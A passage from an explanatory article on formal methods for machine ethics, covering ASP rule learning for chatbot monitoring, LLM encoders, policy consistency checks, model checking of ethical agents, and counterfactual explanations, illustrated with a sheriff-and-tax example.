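| 3 | exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | unethical | unchanged |
| 4 | exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | not unethical | an answer is unethical if it lacks evidence or spreads a false belief |

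The algorithm starts with a very general rule and revises it as cases come in. After case 4, exploiting a customer's emotions is no longer wrong in itself under the learned rules. Yet Dyoub and colleagues write that it is unethical to manipulate customers by making them afraid or sad. The learned rules match the trainer's labels, even where those labels depart from the code the rules are supposed to spell out.

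The trainer also decides in advance which facts a rule can include. If the vocabulary for taxes includes land but not poverty, the program can't learn to spare the poor, however many judged cases it is given. It might learn to spare people without land, but that rule would stop protecting Paul if he acquired a small plot, even if he were still poor.

*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes a working prototype that uses this kind of learning. One program extracts the chatbot's answer, another translates it into ASP and a third evaluates it. If no rule yields a verdict, a human expert labels the case and the system learns a new rule from it. The rules are readable and the system needs few examples to learn them, but the team tested the prototype on only a very small set of cases. Examples of unethical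 conversations are scarce, so the team set up a website to collect more.

### Language models as encoders

A language model can draft actions, effects and labels for any story in seconds. Zhong and colleagues' planner uses one to turn moral principles into code. But code that runs can still describe the case badly, since it might record that the treasury gains 20 coins and leave out that a family goes hungry.

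Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, tested two of the steps that an encoder has to perform. They divide moral advice into four steps:

1. List the available actions.
2. List the consequences of each action.
3. Turn an abstract value, such as loyalty, into a precept for the situation.
4. Check each consequence against the precept.

Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o generated material for all four steps, and human judges rated the reasoning in steps 3 and 4. Galatolo and colleagues then asked 18 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to rate the same reasoning. For step 3, which had five possible ratings, the best model agreed with the human judges 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. For step 4, which had two, the best agreement was 71 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

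The models did better when they wrote the reasoning themselves, with top scores of 80 percent for step 3 and 98 percent for step 4. However, another language model did the scoring, and it matched the human judges on only 75 percent of its test items.

These figures are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Galatolo and colleagues left out closed models and reasoning models. They also assumed that language models can handle steps 1 and 2, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model lists the right effects. Listing the effects is the most important step for an encoding, because a moral test uses only the effects that are listed.

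A tax office could reasonably combine the sources. It could have a language model draft the ordinary effects of a levy, ask experts in tax and welfare to set the thresholds, and use judged cases to find exceptions that nobody had written down. It would then have to check the result.

### Checking that an action can happen

If a modeller misspells `collector(sheriff)` as `colector(sheriff)`, the coin program still runs, but nobody can tax anyone. No tax ever breaks a rule, so the program seems to protect the poor perfectly.

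A similar problem arose in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026), which sets rules for software that uses people's financial data to monitor their mental health. The solver Z3 confirmed that all the rules could hold together, but in the situation it found, nobody collected data, used data, withdrew consent or supervised anything, so two more kinds of test were needed. In the first, the solver tried to construct violations, such as collecting data without valid consent, and found each one impossible. In the second, it confirmed that the software could collect data when it met all the requirements. The second test is more informative because rules that banned everything would also pass the first.

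The coin program needs only three lines for a test of this second kind, once the modeller has removed the events that were fixed in advance:

```
{ occurs(X,T) : possible(X,T) } 1 :- step(T).
some_tax :- occurs(tax(A,B,N),T).
:- not some_tax.
```

The first line lets the solver choose at most one possible action at each step. The last line excludes every history without a tax. If no answer set remains, taxing is impossible from this starting state, and the modeller should look for a misspelling or a precondition that nobody can meet. The same test is useful for each action and each agent, since the missing static law stopped Prince John, but not Robin, from giving.

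Effects can also contradict one another. Gifts and taxes only move coins around, so the total should stay at 125:

```
leak(T) :- T=0..2, #sum{ M,X : coins(X,M,T) } != 125.
```

This rule derives `leak(1)` if the modeller forgot to subtract a gift from Robin's purse, or if two simultaneous gifts of different sizes leave Paul with two balances, because the total then comes to 130. The check is better written as a conclusion than as a constraint, because a constraint would discard the faulty histories and the modeller might never see them.

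### Checking a policy for contradictions and gaps

When two strict rules of an AOPL policy conflict, the usual translation into ASP has no answer set. The modeller can tell that something is wrong, but not which rules are responsible. Inclezan solves this by turning every rule into data. In simplified form, a rule that protects Paul becomes:

```
rule(r1).   type(r1,strict).
head(r1,not_permitted(tax(sheriff,paul))).
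mbr(b(r1),poor(paul)).
text(r1,"The sheriff may not tax the poor.").
```

The second line gives the rule's conclusion, and the third makes Paul's poverty one of its conditions. The solver now reasons about the rules themselves, so it can derive that rules r1 and r2 both apply and have opposite conclusions without producing a contradiction. The `text` line lets the program show the policy's author the two conflicting sentences.

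Inclezan defines several faults, which could arise in a tax policy like this:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Inconsistency | One strict rule permits taxing landowners and another forbids taxing the poor. Paul is a poor landowner. |
| Ambiguity | The same two rules are defaults, and neither has priority. |
| Underspecification | Robin is neither a landowner nor poor, so no rule applies to him. |
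| Conflicting obligations | The sheriff must tax everyone at harvest and must not tax mourners. Paul is in mourning at harvest. |
| Obligation to do something forbidden | The prince orders the sheriff to tax Paul, and the sheriff must obey orders. |

For an underspecified action, the program distinguishes a policy with no rules about the action from one whose rules don't apply, and in the second case it lists the conditions that fail. These gaps matter to a planner that prefers explicitly permitted actions, because it may never choose an action that the policy's author forgot to mention.

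Inclezan ranks three conflicts between duties and permissions by urgency. A duty to do something forbidden is the most urgent, followed by a duty to refrain from something permitted and then a duty to do something underspecified.

The program doesn't repair the policy. Gelfond and Lobo resolved their example of the colonel by assuming that the two conflicting rules were defaults. Inclezan objects that this leaves the decision to an engineer who may know less about the subject than the policy's author. The method also requires complete information about the state, and a rule's conditions can't refer to other permissions or obligations.

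A policy can pass all these checks and still be cruel. "The sheriff may tax anyone, at any rate" is consistent, unambiguous and complete.

### Renaming acts, swapping people and changing facts

Other checks compare verdicts on pairs of cases. In some pairs, the two cases don't differ in any morally important way, so they should get the same verdict. The second word for giving, `donate`, was one such test and showed that the label "generous" depended on the action's name.

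Swapping two people reveals rules that depend on who someone is. Suppose a modeller who is thinking of Paul writes:

```
-permitted(tax(A,paul,N),T) :- possible(tax(A,paul,N),T).
```

As long as Paul is the only poor person, this gives the same results as a rule about the poor. If Marian also has only 5 coins, the two should be interchangeable. In general, if π swaps two people who are alike in every morally relevant respect, then a verdict V on action a in state s should satisfy

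V(π(s), π(a)) = V(s, a).

The equation fails here because the program forbids taxing Paul but allows the same tax on Marian when the two change places. Whoever runs the test must decide which facts are morally relevant. For example, swapping Robin and the sheriff should change the verdict on taking the prince's coins, because only the sheriff holds an office.

A language model should also draft the same encoding whichever language the story is in, but it may not. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' explanations of their moral judgements in several languages and found that the moral values in them varied with the language. To check for this, a modeller could have the model encode the story of Paul's tax from English and Hindi versions, and treat any difference in the labels as a fault.

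In the other kind of pair, one relevant fact changes and the verdict should change too. If Paul's balance rises from 5 coins to 50, the ban on taxing him should no longer apply. If the sheriff loses his office, the next tax he collects should count as theft. The chatbot's first learned rule would fail this test, because it classifies an answer as unethical whether or not there is evidence for it.

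The 2021 prototype shows a verdict changing as intended. The chatbot recommends a product as environmentally friendly, and the following learned rule applies:

```
unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).
```

The program has no information about whether the slogan is relevant, so it judges the answer unethical. When Dyoub and colleagues add the fact that the slogan is relevant, the program no longer does so. But because of the same `not`, it also judges an answer unethical if the translation program misses such a fact. A tester should therefore delete facts as well as change them, to see which verdicts depend on missing information.

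### Proving what an agent will choose

Individual tests can miss a bad combination of circumstances. Model checking explores every possible run of a system, or of a model of it, and checks whether a stated property holds in all of them. If the property fails, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a run that violates the property.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, applied this to an agent that chooses between plans. They proved that it selects the most ethical available plan, "to the best of its beliefs". *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes one of the scenarios, in which an uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Its policy ranks harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property.

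| Landing place | What the plan puts at risk |
|---|---|
| Empty field | nothing |
| Empty public road | property |
| Field with power lines | property |
| Field with people in it | people |

The checker went through every combination of available plans, at most 2⁴ = 16. It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

Dennis and Fisher describe a second proof, about a robot that can step in when a person walks towards danger. The robot compares two or three possible tasks under Asimov's three laws. For each pair of tasks and each law, the checker tried all three possibilities: the first task is better, the second is better, or neither is. With three tasks, there are 27 combinations per law. The proof showed that the robot breaks the third law, which protects the robot, only if every alternative breaks the first or second.

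Such a proof covers only the version of the agent that was checked. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, points out that engineers often have to rewrite an agent in the checker's own language, with no guarantee that the new version matches the original. The checker AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), which Dennis and Fisher use, avoids this problem because, according to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), it checks the program that the agent will run.

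However, the theorem relies on a model of the agent's surroundings. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the 2016 agent receives its plans from a planning system that has already marked which principles each plan affects. If the planner marks a field as empty when there are people in it, the aircraft may land on them even though the theorem is true.

The property proved for JUNO has similar gaps:

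□(B(fire) ⇒ ◇D(evacuate))

Here □ means "always", ◇ "eventually", B "the agent believes" and D "the agent attempts". Whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it will eventually try to evacuate the house. Dennis and colleagues proved this for every sequence of contexts, for both a utilitarian and a Kantian version of the agent. The proof doesn't cover whether the smoke alarm works, whether the attempt succeeds or how long the agent takes to make it. A corresponding property for the sheriff would be

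□(B(poor(paul)) ⇒ ¬D(tax(paul))).

A sheriff who never looks into Paul's purse could satisfy this and tax him every day.

Later work applies formal proof to other systems. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes how Priya and Rao used a logic of obligation and time to examine loan-prediction systems and COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will reoffend. Ghosh and Smith classified a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, then checked its behaviour as the environment changed.

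*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), however, considers complete formal verification of a whole complex system unrealistic. Costantini adds that proofs before deployment are not enough when agents learn or when new agents can join the system. She proposes that agents also check themselves while running and take countermeasures if a condition fails. For example, a tax program could count the poor after every collection and suspend further levies if the number had risen.

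### Tracing a verdict to its rules

Someone affected by a decision may want to know which rule led to it. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, answer such questions by working out what would have happened otherwise. Their example is a program that schedules nurses under twenty policies, most of them about individual preferences. Ignoring a preference adds 3 penalty points. Understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus 1 for each missing nurse, so assigning one nurse to a shift that needs three adds 7.

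A user might ask why Zelda has 3 February off. The program adds a constraint that forbids that day off, solves the problem again and looks for new penalties. It finds a 3-point penalty for breaking the rule that Zelda's first day off must be a Saturday. Each rule has an English sentence attached, which the program uses to write the explanation. The sheriff's program could explain in the same way why it did not tax Paul. It would force a tax on him, find the penalty and print "The sheriff may not tax the poor."

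The method is less reliable when the search is long. To explain why another nurse, Howard, didn't have a certain day shift, the solver would have to consider every nurse's preferences. The program stops the solver once it has gone five seconds without finding a new schedule, and uses the last one it found. In that schedule, a nurse called Yanni has to work a night shift against her wishes. The explanation includes the claim that "all possible schedules would violate policies", which the program hasn't established because it stopped the solver before it had tried them all. There is a note that other schedules might violate different policies, but it doesn't cover the possibility that one might violate none.

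Merhout and Inclezan showed the two explanations to 12 people:

| Response | Zelda | Howard |
|---|---|---|
| Made sense at once | 9 | 9 |
| Made sense after rereading | 2 | 3 |
| Did not make sense | 1 | 0 |
| Had enough information or more | 9 | 7 |
| Needed more information | 3 | 5 |

Most people found the explanations clear, but the sample is tiny, and the survey measured how well people felt they understood. It didn't test whether they could predict the program's next decision or notice the overstatement about Howard.

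### A correct proof about a wrong description

Critics can object that formal work gives false assurance, because a proof can be valid even when the world is badly described. Dennis and Fisher report a supporting case from their own work. They wanted a smart home to evacuate its residents in a fire, and to turn on the lights at night so that people could find their way out. They gave "the lights are on" a utility of −1, for the electricity, and "people are safe" a utility of 10. The house then did not evacuate anyone in the dark, because the doctrine of double effect forbids using a bad fact as a means, and the lights being on was both a slightly bad fact and a means to safety.

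The reasoning program had applied the doctrine correctly. The description also looked sensible, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it. They therefore reject the idea that a system is correct once the people affected have approved its values. The designers couldn't agree on a repair at first, but they now lean towards making electricity use a separate consequence of the lights, so that it is no longer a means to the rescue.

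Defenders of explicit encodings can reply that people can at least inspect the description and dispute it. In the smart home, the fault is a single number attached to the wrong fact, and anyone who disagrees can propose a specific change. Such an error would be much harder to find in a system that had learned its behaviour from examples and had no readable rules. But the case also shows that people need both to read an encoding and to see what it implies in particular situations, such as a fire at night.

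The scenarios should therefore come from outside the encoding. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes one established method, the ethical Turing test proposed by Anderson and colleagues. The test compares a machine's choices in a set of dilemmas with an ethicist's, and the machine passes if enough of them match. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that adapts to its users could rerun standard scenarios after each change and flag preferences that conflict with accepted standards.

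This still leaves open who gets to object. Dennis and colleagues ask whom the designers consult about values and, more importantly, whom they leave out. Paul is unlikely to read ASP, but designers could translate the properties they have proved into ordinary language, as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* recommends. If the tax office published "The sheriff never knowingly taxes anyone with fewer than 10 coins", Paul could argue that 10 is too low, or ask how the sheriff finds out how many coins people have.
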